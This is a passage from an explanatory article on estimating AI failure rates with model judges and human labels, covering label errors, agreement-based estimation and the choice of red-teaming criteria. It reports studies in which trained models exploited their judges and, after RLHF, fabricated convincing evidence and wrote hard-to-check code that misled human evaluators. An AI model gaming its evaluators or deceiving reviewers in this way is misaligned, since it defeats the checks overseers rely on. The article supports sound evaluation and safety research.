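| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 35% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama or Gemma flags the answer | 56% | 45% |

Zhou attributes this to a weakness the judges share. When they see a proposed answer, they assess how plausible it looks. When a judge had to commit to its own answer first, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. This works for questions that the judge can solve and that have a single correct answer, but it is harder to apply to a criterion such as whether advice is harmful.

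Self-judging is an extreme case, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found similar results with separate judges. Wang trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics, using 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new questions never rose by more than 4 percentage points. When the same training rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain, so its lack of progress may not be due to the judges.

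Better judges lost less of their sensitivity. The best one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, caught 84% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 53% later. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge fell from 55% to 1%. Judges had typically lost 30% of their original sensitivity after only 13 to 49 training steps of 64 answers each.

Judges that reason before scoring may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against non-reasoning judges exploited them severely, but models trained against reasoning judges also earned rising scores from a separate, stronger judge. This is encouraging, although the stronger judge was itself a language model, and Zhou's results show that a judge can be fooled even if it was not used in training.

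### Training on human approval

People can also label a model's outputs less reliably after developers train it to win human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains the language model to get high scores from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports an early test of whether this training makes errors harder for people to detect.

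Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They hired 35 people to decide within three minutes which option was correct. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators assessed answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

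| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' true accuracy. On the programming task, the evaluators' sensitivity fell from about 70% to 52%. Wen and colleagues compared questions that the models had answered wrongly both before and after RLHF, so the decline did not come from a change in which questions they got wrong. The evaluators also spent as much time on the later answers as on the earlier ones. After RLHF, the models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Models trained on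 the true answers misled people far less.

An automated detector also performed poorly. Other researchers had shown that a classifier using a model's internal activations could almost perfectly identify flawed programs from a model they had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own models, and it did little better than guessing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this experiment's results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not recognize correct answers, and the language model usually could not find them. Persuasion was therefore the easiest way to earn a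 reward.

They fixed these problems in the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the problem of missing information but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but the model did not exploit the reward model as it had in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limit on information was deliberate, because real raters often cannot check a long source.

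The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF usually misleads people. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, however, so the finding that evaluators missed more errors in the trained models' answers still stands, whatever caused the training to go wrong. The programming result is also less affected. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues did not run a corrected version. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

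*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of an assistant's responses receiving the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unsupported claims and other misleading language also became more common. This is evidence that approval and honesty can diverge, but it does not measure how often people miss a failure.

### The cost of keeping error rates current

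The most reliable remedy is to have people label a fresh random sample of each model's outputs. These labels can be used alone or with PPI. At 500 labels per model, ten models need 5,000 labels, whereas a shared calibration set might need only 500.

Checking whether a judge's old error rates still apply to a new model can take as many labels as measuring the new model's failure rate directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the false-positive rate from 4% to 6%, an evaluator needs about 1,900 labelled non-failures from each model. Labelling a random sample of 1,900 outputs from the new model would measure a 5% failure rate to within about one percentage point, without any judge. Reusing the old error rates saves the most labelling when evaluators have good evidence from earlier models that the rates are stable, or when they need to detect only large changes.

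Keeping one labeller out of training takes less work. It prevents the model from learning that labeller's mistakes directly, but Zhou's results suggest that the labeller's sensitivity should still be remeasured after training. Developers also need to avoid using the held-out labeller to choose between training runs, because if they train 20 versions and release the one it flags least often, they are again selecting for outputs that it fails to flag.

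Repeating the two-stage audit of flagged and unflagged outputs can detect changes after release. Schultzberg makes a similar recommendation for product changes. Developers who release changes based only on a judge's scores don't observe how those changes would have performed in a user trial, so they still need to send a random share of them to trials.

These audits have to be large when failures are rare. In the filtering example, people would need to read about 1,400 of the remaining outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. About 30 failures would be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity as large as the one Wang measured for the best judge, from 84% to 53%. If the model failed 0.2% of the time, people would have to read about 15,000 randomly sampled outputs to find 30 failures, and further training could make the result out of date.

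## When the human reference labels are wrong

Every correction so far treats the human labels as correct. If people miss failures or raise false alarms, the corrected result estimates the reference rate, the share of outputs that people would call failures. The reference rate can be well below the true failure rate.

Suppose a model fails on 286 of every 10,000 outputs, and human reviewers miss 30% of failures but never raise a false alarm. They will find about 200 failures, or 2% of outputs. If a perfect judge labels the same outputs, it will flag all 286. Prediction-powered inference treats the 86 extra flags as the judge's false alarms and subtracts them, so the corrected rate is 2%, although the true rate is 2.9%. Running the judge on another million outputs would only narrow the interval around 2%.

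The Rogan-Gladen estimator can do even worse if the share of failures differs between the calibration set and the test set. Suppose the same reviewers label 100 failures and 100 other outputs. They miss 30 of the failures, so they label 130 outputs as non-failures. The perfect judge flags those 30, so its false-positive rate appears to be 30/130, or 23%. If it then flags 2.9% of a model's outputs, the corrected failure rate is negative.

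The reference rate can also be too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the formula for the flagged rate to human labels. If reviewers have a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a model that fails 0.1% of the time will have a reference rate of about 0.57%.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated how errors in human labels affect confidence intervals. In each of 1,000 simulated studies, a classifier scored 50,000 items, two people labelled about 5,000 of them, and a standard correction used the combined human labels to adjust the classifier's scores. The 95% intervals for the overall rate contained the true value 82% of the time when the human labels were good, 57% when they were noisier, and 43% in the hardest setting. The estimates were within a percentage point of the truth on average,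 but individual estimates were often off by more than their intervals allowed. Combining two people's labels did not solve the problem because both people tended to mislabel the same hard items.

### How often careful labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions, then asked people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. The true rate could be higher because people checked only the labels that the algorithm selected. The approach also works badly when errors are frequent and consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 documents, found that a model trained on the faulty labels reproduced the errors with high confidence.

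Later checks of ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, found many more errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the labels on its 50,000 validation images are wrong according to one human relabelling, and 15.7% according to another. Wrong labels were much more common among apparent model failures. They appeared on 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Guo also asked one annotator to check part of a harder image benchmark. The annotator's labels implied that 41% of the existing ones were wrong. Guo raised this to 57% to allow for errors the annotator had missed, which implies that the annotator missed nearly 30% of the wrong labels.

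Experts also make many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in a notice, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

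In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine problems in their own subfields from six benchmarks. In a benchmark on condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 of the 50 problems and removed one. In three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, they attributed 148 of 152 apparent model errors to faulty problems, wrong reference answers or bad grading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, and 78.7% on the 116 they kept after the review.

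For most of these benchmarks, the physicists checked only the questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong. This saves work, but it finds only the errors that made the model look worse. Wrong answers that matched a wrong reference still got credit.

Safety researchers often select cases for review in a similar way. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people with experience of attacking models labelled 600 responses to harmful requests. Their labels differed from an automated evaluator's verdicts on 84 responses. Reviewers labelled those 84 again without seeing either earlier verdict, and reversed the human label on 18. This lowered the evaluator's measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But nobody relabelled the 516 responses on which the evaluator and the first labeller agreed, so the review could only raise the evaluator's measured accuracy. *CRADLE Bench* (2025),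 a benchmark on mental health crises, has the same limitation, because a psychologist reviewed only the 131 of its 600 test items on which language models had disagreed with the human labels.

The second review made a large difference where failures were rare. In a random sample of 100 responses from GPT-5.5, the first labellers had marked five as failures, and the reviewers rejected all five. That lowers the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate under these attacks from about 10% to 3%.

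Labels on agents' transcripts, which record every step of a task, seem more reliable when the question is simple. For *ATBench* (2026), two reviewers checked each of 1,000 transcripts, and a third settled disagreements. They changed the safe-or-unsafe label on only 5, but revised more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, on 129 of the 497 unsafe transcripts. The reviewers could see the labels they were checking, which may have made them less likely to object.

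In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people who rated the same agent episodes gave identical ratings of tool-call risk 91.5% of the time. If each episode has one correct rating, at least one person was wrong whenever two ratings differed, so the average error rate was at least about 4%. It could be much higher, since people who agree can both be wrong.

Labellers make some of these errors because they lack expertise. The labellers for *AI Security Leaderboard* were not experts in subjects such as chemistry, so they judged whether a technical answer was specific enough for an expert to check, rather than whether it was accurate. Time pressure and plausible arguments can also lead people to accept wrong answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) also identifies fatigue and long or difficult texts as causes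 of error, which can lead several people to make the same mistake.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate how often each of several labellers errs when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each labeller's sensitivity and false-positive rate. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is a failure, giving more weight to the labellers who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

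The method works because labellers who err independently agree more often than chance only to the extent that both respond to the truth. The covariance between two labellers' verdicts measures this excess agreement and equals θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂. If labeller A's covariance with B is twice its covariance with C, then B's J is twice C's.

Whether the labellers' verdicts are enough to estimate the failure rate depends on the number of labellers. Two yes-or-no labellers can produce four combinations of verdicts. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent equations, but there are five unknowns: the failure rate and two error rates for each labeller.

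| Labellers | Populations | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Three labellers are therefore enough if their errors are independent and each labeller's verdicts carry some information. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. An evaluator could, for example, use ordinary conversations and user-reported ones. But each labeller must have the same error rates in both groups, which may not hold if the reported conversations contain more blatant failures.

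With only two labellers and one population, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to labels from two language models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Its results therefore depend on those human labels and on the method's assumptions about accuracy.

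Even when there are enough equations, they have two solutions, because swapping the labels "failure" and "not a failure" fits the data equally well. Egami and Shin choose between them by assuming that at least one particular labeller is better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instead chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. But the majority can be wrong. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted 78.6% of wrong answers on one benchmark. It accepted correct answers slightly more often, so it was still better than chance, but a majority vote over its repeated verdicts would accept most wrong answers.

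### When labellers share a blind spot

All these calculations assume that labellers err independently given the true label. One labeller missing a failure must not make another more likely to miss it, and the same must hold for false alarms.

Suppose that two judges each find 40 failures among 10,000 outputs, that 32 of these are the same, and that neither judge raises false alarms. The only unknowns are then the total number of failures and each judge's sensitivity. Judge A found 32 of the 40 failures that judge B found, which suggests that A's sensitivity is 80%. If A's 40 failures are 80% of the total, there are 50 failures. The judges found 48 different failures between them, so they appear to have missed only 2.

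But if the outputs contain another 50 failures of a kind that neither judge can recognise, each judge will still find 40, with 32 of them in common. The true total is then 100, and each judge's sensitivity is 40%. There could equally be 500 or 5,000 hidden failures. A third judge that also cannot recognise this kind of failure would not reveal them.

The estimate can be far too low even when the judges catch some failures of every kind. Suppose two judges each catch 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones, and there are 40 of each. Each judge will find about 46 failures, about 38 of which the other will also find. The same calculation then gives an estimate of 56 failures in total, although there are 80.

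Shared errors also make labellers look more accurate than they are. If two judges have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, they will agree more with each other than with a human reviewer who doesn't make those mistakes. Dawid and Skene's method may then estimate a lower accuracy for the reviewer than for the judges.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that labellers' verdicts can't narrow down the failure rate without some assumption about the labellers' errors. If each pattern of verdicts is as common among failures as among other outputs, the observed frequencies will be the same whether the failure rate is 0%, 100% or anything in between. Assuming that labellers flag failures at least as often as other outputs doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. Under assumptions this weak, a valid 95% confidence interval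 has to run from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

Some methods replace independence with a weaker assumption. Egami and Shin require labellers to err independently only among outputs with similar measured features, such as length and content. This would solve the problem with blatant and subtle failures if those features distinguished the two. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes models in which judges' labels can depend on one another or on a shared, unmeasured source of difficulty. These methods still need an assumption about the form of the dependence.

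With four or more labellers, an evaluator has more equations than unknowns and can use the extra ones to test whether the labellers' errors are independent. The test can detect many shared errors, but it can't detect failures that every labeller treats as harmless, because they look the same as harmless outputs. Measures of uncertainty based on disagreement have the same weakness. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out, a unanimous panel gets an uncertainty score of zero whether it is right or wrong.

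Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item belongs to one of a few classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if judges rate quality on a scale and true quality varies continuously, the method converges on the wrong values, so more data does not correct the error.

### Separating quality from a judge's taste

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for judges that choose the better of two answers. Many of these judges prefer elaborate answers to terse ones of equal quality. The limit concerns attempts to estimate this preference from a large number of the judge's choices and then remove its effect.

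In the usual statistical model, the judge's preference depends on the difference in quality between the answers, plus a fixed bonus for the elaborate answer if only one is elaborate. Suppose the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 73% of the time. The elaborate answer could be one unit better on the model's scale, with no bonus, or the answers could be equally good, with a bonus of one unit. Adding one unit to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting one from the bonus leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show how much of the preference is due to quality and how much to the judge's taste for elaboration.

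Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real judges. In 48 sets of comparisons, every value of the bonus fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Methods that appear to estimate the bonus do so by assuming that quality is unrelated to elaboration. On test answers built to satisfy this assumption, a small Llama judge identified 82% of the five best answers with the correction, compared with 50% without it. But on a set of summaries where people gave longer ones higher scores, a similar correction reduced the share of the best summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

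An evaluator can measure the judge's taste for elaboration by showing it the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. The evaluator has to make sure that the elaboration adds nothing useful, so that both versions have the same quality. Any preference must then come from taste or from the order in which the judge sees the versions, and swapping the order separates these. With 40 pairs, changing the bonus for elaboration by up to one unit changed the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 173, far more than the change of about 2 needed to exclude a value from a 95% interval.

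An evaluator can also collect trusted labels for a few comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each number of labels. However, the trials covered only 60 sets of answers, so the share of sets at risk of a harmful correction could still be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many useful corrections, applying them only 34% of the time with ten trusted labels and 59% with 40. Xu and colleagues allow a stronger judge to supply these labels, but that would not help if the stronger judge had the same taste.

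### What an evaluator can still establish

An evaluator who can limit how often human reviewers err can use the earlier bounds for an automated labeller to calculate a worst-case range. If reviewers catch at least a share t of failures and wrongly flag at most a share g of other outputs, the true failure rate is between (r − g)/(1 − g) and r/t, where r is the reference rate. Suppose the reference rate is 2% and reviewers catch at least 70% of failures. If they wrongly flag at most 0.5% of other outputs, the true failure rate is between 1.5% and 2.9%. If they might wrongly flag as many as 2%, the lower limit is zero. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that no method can narrow this range for yes-or-no labels without further information.

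The same division applies when people supply the failures used to test an automated labeller. In the earlier example, the labeller caught 45 of 50 known failures and flagged none of 1,000 outputs, which gave an upper bound of 0.47%. If people recognise only 70% of failures, the 50 include none of the kinds they miss. The 0.47% is then a bound on the reference rate, and dividing it by 0.7 gives a bound of 0.67% on the true rate.

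The evaluator needs evidence for t, and can get it by planting known failures among the outputs that people review and counting how many the reviewers find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers this way by inserting errors into ten psychology papers, because human peer review varied too much in quality to serve as a reference. The first errors were so basic that the benchmark could not distinguish between AI models. An evaluator who planted failures that were this easy to find would overestimate the reviewers' sensitivity.

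Expert review can also reveal failures that ordinary reviewers miss, provided that the experts read some of the outputs those reviewers cleared. Suppose two people review 10,000 outputs and both clear 9,700 of them. Any failures they both missed are among the 9,700, so an expert who reads only the other 300 won't find them. If the expert also reads a random 1,000 of the cleared outputs and finds no failures, then with 95% confidence the 9,700 contain at most about 29 failures.

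Chew and Williams build this into a correction. The evaluator sets each output's chance of expert review in advance, gives agreed cases a lower but non-zero chance, and weights the results accordingly. In the simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time, but they were wider. In the hardest setting, with about 500 expert labels, the corrected intervals were 13 percentage points wide. Intervals based on the ordinary reviewers' labels were less than 3 points wide but contained the true rate only 43% of the time.

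A large share of wrong labels is fairly easy to measure, but measuring a small share precisely takes many checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to measure an 8% share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. That margin would be too wide to certify a failure rate below 0.3%. Any mistakes the expert makes also carry over into the corrected rate, as Chew and Williams acknowledge.

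Some failures can be confirmed without relying on anyone's opinion. An evaluator can run a program to see whether it crashes, or check whether an agent deleted a file. For a set of 68 math problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The check is reliable only if the formal statement matches the intended problem. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch AI warns that they may contain errors.

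Direct confirmation greatly reduces false alarms, so it can support a strong lower bound on the failure rate. It doesn't provide an upper bound, because many failures leave no obvious trace. Bad medical advice, for example, might harm someone months later without anyone connecting the injury to the chatbot. To get an upper bound from confirmed failures, an evaluator needs to know the minimum share of failures that would be confirmed.

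## When people disagree about what counts as a failure

Reviewers can disagree about whether an answer is a failure without any of them misreading it, because they may apply different criteria. In an example from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an attacker asks a language model for fake news. The model writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered car and adds that the story is false. One reviewer might call this a failure because the model went along with the request, while another might pass it because nobody would believe the story.

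An ambiguous criterion defines several failure rates, one for each way of reading it, whereas labelling errors against a fixed criterion still leave a single true rate, θ, to estimate. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs comply with prohibited requests, that 2% could plausibly cause harm, and that a model judge flags 6%. If the evaluator corrects the judge's figure using reference labels based on compliance, the estimate will be about 5%. If the labels are based on harm, it will be about 2%. Both corrections work, because each removes the judge's departures from the criterion used for the reference labels. Labelling more outputs would make both estimates more precise, but it could not determine which one is the failure rate.

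If the instructions leave the choice of criterion to the raters, the result is a mixture. Suppose that one rater labels each output, and that 60% of raters look for compliance and 40% look for harm. The reference rate will be

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2% = 3.8%,

which is not the failure rate under either criterion. If the proportions are reversed in the next test, the rate will fall to 3.2% even though the model has not changed. Estimating the raters' accuracy from their agreement doesn't help either, because Dawid and Skene's method assumes one right answer per output and would treat the less common reading as error.

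*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement that need different remedies. Raters who misunderstand or misapply the task need better training and checking. If the written policy is ambiguous, its writers need to clarify it. If raters hold different values, the developer has to decide how to take their views into account. The last two causes overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Most projects settle all three kinds of disagreement by majority vote.

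### Eight labellers on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Only 5 of the papers develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none. Another 23 adopt a definition from earlier work, and 18 let the labelling model decide what counts as harmful (a few papers do both). In most of the papers, the criterion therefore comes from a dataset, classifier or judge prompt that somebody else created. With one such prompt, the model rates harmfulness from 1 to 5 without being told what counts as harmful, while another prompt lists 14 kinds of harm. The reviewed papers come from major academic venues and describe their work as red teaming, so the proportions may differ in industry reports.

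Wan and colleagues applied eight automated labellers to the same outputs to find out how much the choice of labeller matters. They put 520 harmful requests from a public collection to two older Meta models, using an attack that searches for text to add to each request. One labeller was a list of refusal phrases, which counts any response without such a phrase as a failure. Three were classifiers, and four were prompts for GPT-4o. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and counted 48 failures. In the table, missed failures and false alarms are measured against these human labels.

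| Labeller | Flagged rate, Llama 2 7B | Flagged rate, Llama 3 8B | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
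| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

On the same 520 responses from Llama 3, the HarmBench classifier labels 1.9% as failures and OpenAI Moderation labels 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier flags Llama 2 more often than Llama 3, and OpenAI Moderation does the reverse. The human labels show little difference between the models, and the other six labellers put them within one percentage point of each other. OpenAI Moderation agrees least with the human labels, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, it is the only labeller with a statistically significant difference between the models.

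Some of the gap between 1.9% and 7.7% comes from plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 40 of Llama 3's responses, but 34 of those were not failures according to the human labels. Nearly all of the 34 appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. This labeller is given the response without the request and tends to flag refusals that mention a bomb. No sensible criterion would count such a refusal as a failure, so an evaluator could treat these flags as false alarms and correct for them.

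Other differences come from the criterion for failure. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 failures it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 failures, and 14 of those 16 were also misinformation, such as fake reviews. Its instructions require a failure to be an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. Whether a half-convincing fake review is a failure depends on what the evaluator wants to measure and can't be determined from calibration data.

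The cutoff on a scoring scale has a similar effect. It is part of the criterion, since it determines how harmful an answer must be to count as a failure. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on the 1–5 scale, the failure rate across both models was 4.6%. When they counted only the maximum score, as some published studies do, the rate fell to 1.3%. Changing the cutoff on the 0–10 scale barely changed the rate, because GPT-4o mostly gave scores near 0 or 10.

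The human labels do not settle these questions, because they come from one person who wrote the criterion after labelling a pilot set. Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit reference rather than the truth. The labeller sometimes lacked the knowledge to apply even this criterion. For example, someone who can tell whether code would work may still accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

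### Compliance and harmful consequences

Much of the disagreement arises because labellers often combine two questions: whether the model did what a prohibited request asked, and whether the output could cause harm. The list of refusal phrases is a crude test of whether the model complied. Llama Guard 3 instead classifies the output as safe or unsafe.

Wan and colleagues' criterion depends on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a response counts as a failure if it offers steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. In one response, the model agreed to a request about making a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. This was not a failure under their criterion because the recipe did not carry out the request, but it would count as one under the phrase list if it contained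 none of the listed phrases.

A compliance criterion counts jokes and useless instructions as failures, which raises the failure rate. It can also lower the rate by leaving out harmful answers to innocent requests, such as dangerous advice to someone who asked about a headache. A criterion based on consequences includes the dangerous advice and leaves out the useless instructions, but labellers need more expertise to apply it. If a more capable model complies as often as its predecessor but gives instructions that are more likely to work, its compliance rate stays the same while the harm increases.

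Some labellers measure neither. Wan and colleagues tried a ninth labeller, which detects toxic language, but left it out of the comparison. It flagged only 3 of the 1,040 responses and missed all 48 failures, because most of the harmful answers were politely worded instructions.

### When two failure rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the steps that lead from an idea to a number. They use measurement theory, which social scientists developed for abstract and contested concepts such as democracy.

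- The concept is the broad idea, such as safety, which people understand in different ways.
- The definition says precisely which outputs count as failures, for which distribution of requests, and under what conditions. It fixes the estimand.
- The instrument is the set of prompts, the labeller and the procedure that the evaluator actually uses.
- The measurement is the resulting rate, which estimates the estimand.

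Correcting for labelling error can remove the difference between the measured failure rate and the true rate under a chosen definition of failure. It can't fix a definition that doesn't match the concept, so a developer and a critic could agree on every label and still disagree about whether the definition captures safety.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that it make sense to compare their estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however accurately each was measured. Comparing one model's compliance rate with another's rate of harmful answers is the same kind of mistake. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to be a good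 measure of its own estimand.

Comparisons between kinds of harm can also be incoherent. If a model fails on 20% of prompts about crime and 40% of prompts about adult content, the adult-content prompts may have been easier to answer. The comparison makes sense if both sets represent what users ask, because the rates then measure how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

Everyone has good practical reasons to use the same labeller, even an imperfect one. HarmBench and StrongREJECT each prescribe a single labeller to make results easier to compare. Researchers then can't choose the labeller that makes their model look best, and other groups can repeat their tests. People are unlikely to agree on a definition of harm soon, and developers need to compare models in the meantime. If the labeller's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same for every model, and it is better than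 chance, the flagged rates will on average rank the models correctly.

Some of Wan and colleagues' results support this argument. They also tested an attack that alters the model itself to suppress refusals. According to all eight labellers' labels, this attack was more effective than the one that adds text to requests, by 58 to 91 percentage points. When differences are this large, almost any labeller will give the same ranking.

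Chouldechova and colleagues reply that using the same procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison, because a judge's error rates can differ between models, as Fiedler found with Gemma 3 and Qwen. They add that the same procedure is not necessary, because an evaluator comparing toxic speech in English and French, for example, needs the same definition for both languages but different instruments.

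In one study, the choice of judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. The attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. Adopting either judge as the standard would have ended the disagreement without showing which ranking was right.

The case for a fixed labeller is even weaker when the aim is a guarantee. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too low can show which of two people is heavier, but not whether either is below a weight limit. Similarly, a consistent labeller may rank models correctly without showing that any of them fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs.

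### When both labels are reasonable

A single rater may also find more than one label reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two reasons. The task may leave out context that would reveal what a speaker meant, or it may use a vague concept, such as "stereotype", without defining it.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters must pick one label even if they consider more than one reasonable. Suppose that 30% of raters label an output a failure and 70% do not. Each rater may consider only the chosen label reasonable. Alternatively, 60% may consider both labels reasonable and choose between them at random, while the other 40% see no failure. The observed split would be the same, although twice as many raters would accept the label "failure". Guerdan and colleagues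 prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases.

An evaluator who chooses a model judge by how well it agrees with people can overlook a good one, because a judge and a rater who would select the same labels if allowed several may choose differently when they have to pick one. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, the usual approach selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by Guerdan and colleagues' method, which takes account of every label that a rater considers reasonable. In an earlier version of the experiments, with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked seventh by agreement with forced choices.

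The 31% is a maximum, and it depends on how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this rate because the existing datasets recorded only forced choices. They tried a range of values based on how the language models behaved. The best of the usual agreement measures did nearly as well as their own until they assumed that about 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

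The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. Another is to let raters select every label they consider reasonable. An evaluator who already has a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for about 100 outputs, which worked nearly as well in the experiments as having full information. The evaluator still has to decide whether a "maybe" counts as a failure, but can state that decision openly instead of leaving it to each rater.

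### How much depends on the raters

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of safety ratings for each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited 123 US raters from a range of age and ethnic groups and removed 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 had each rated every conversation. Safety experts also labelled every conversation.

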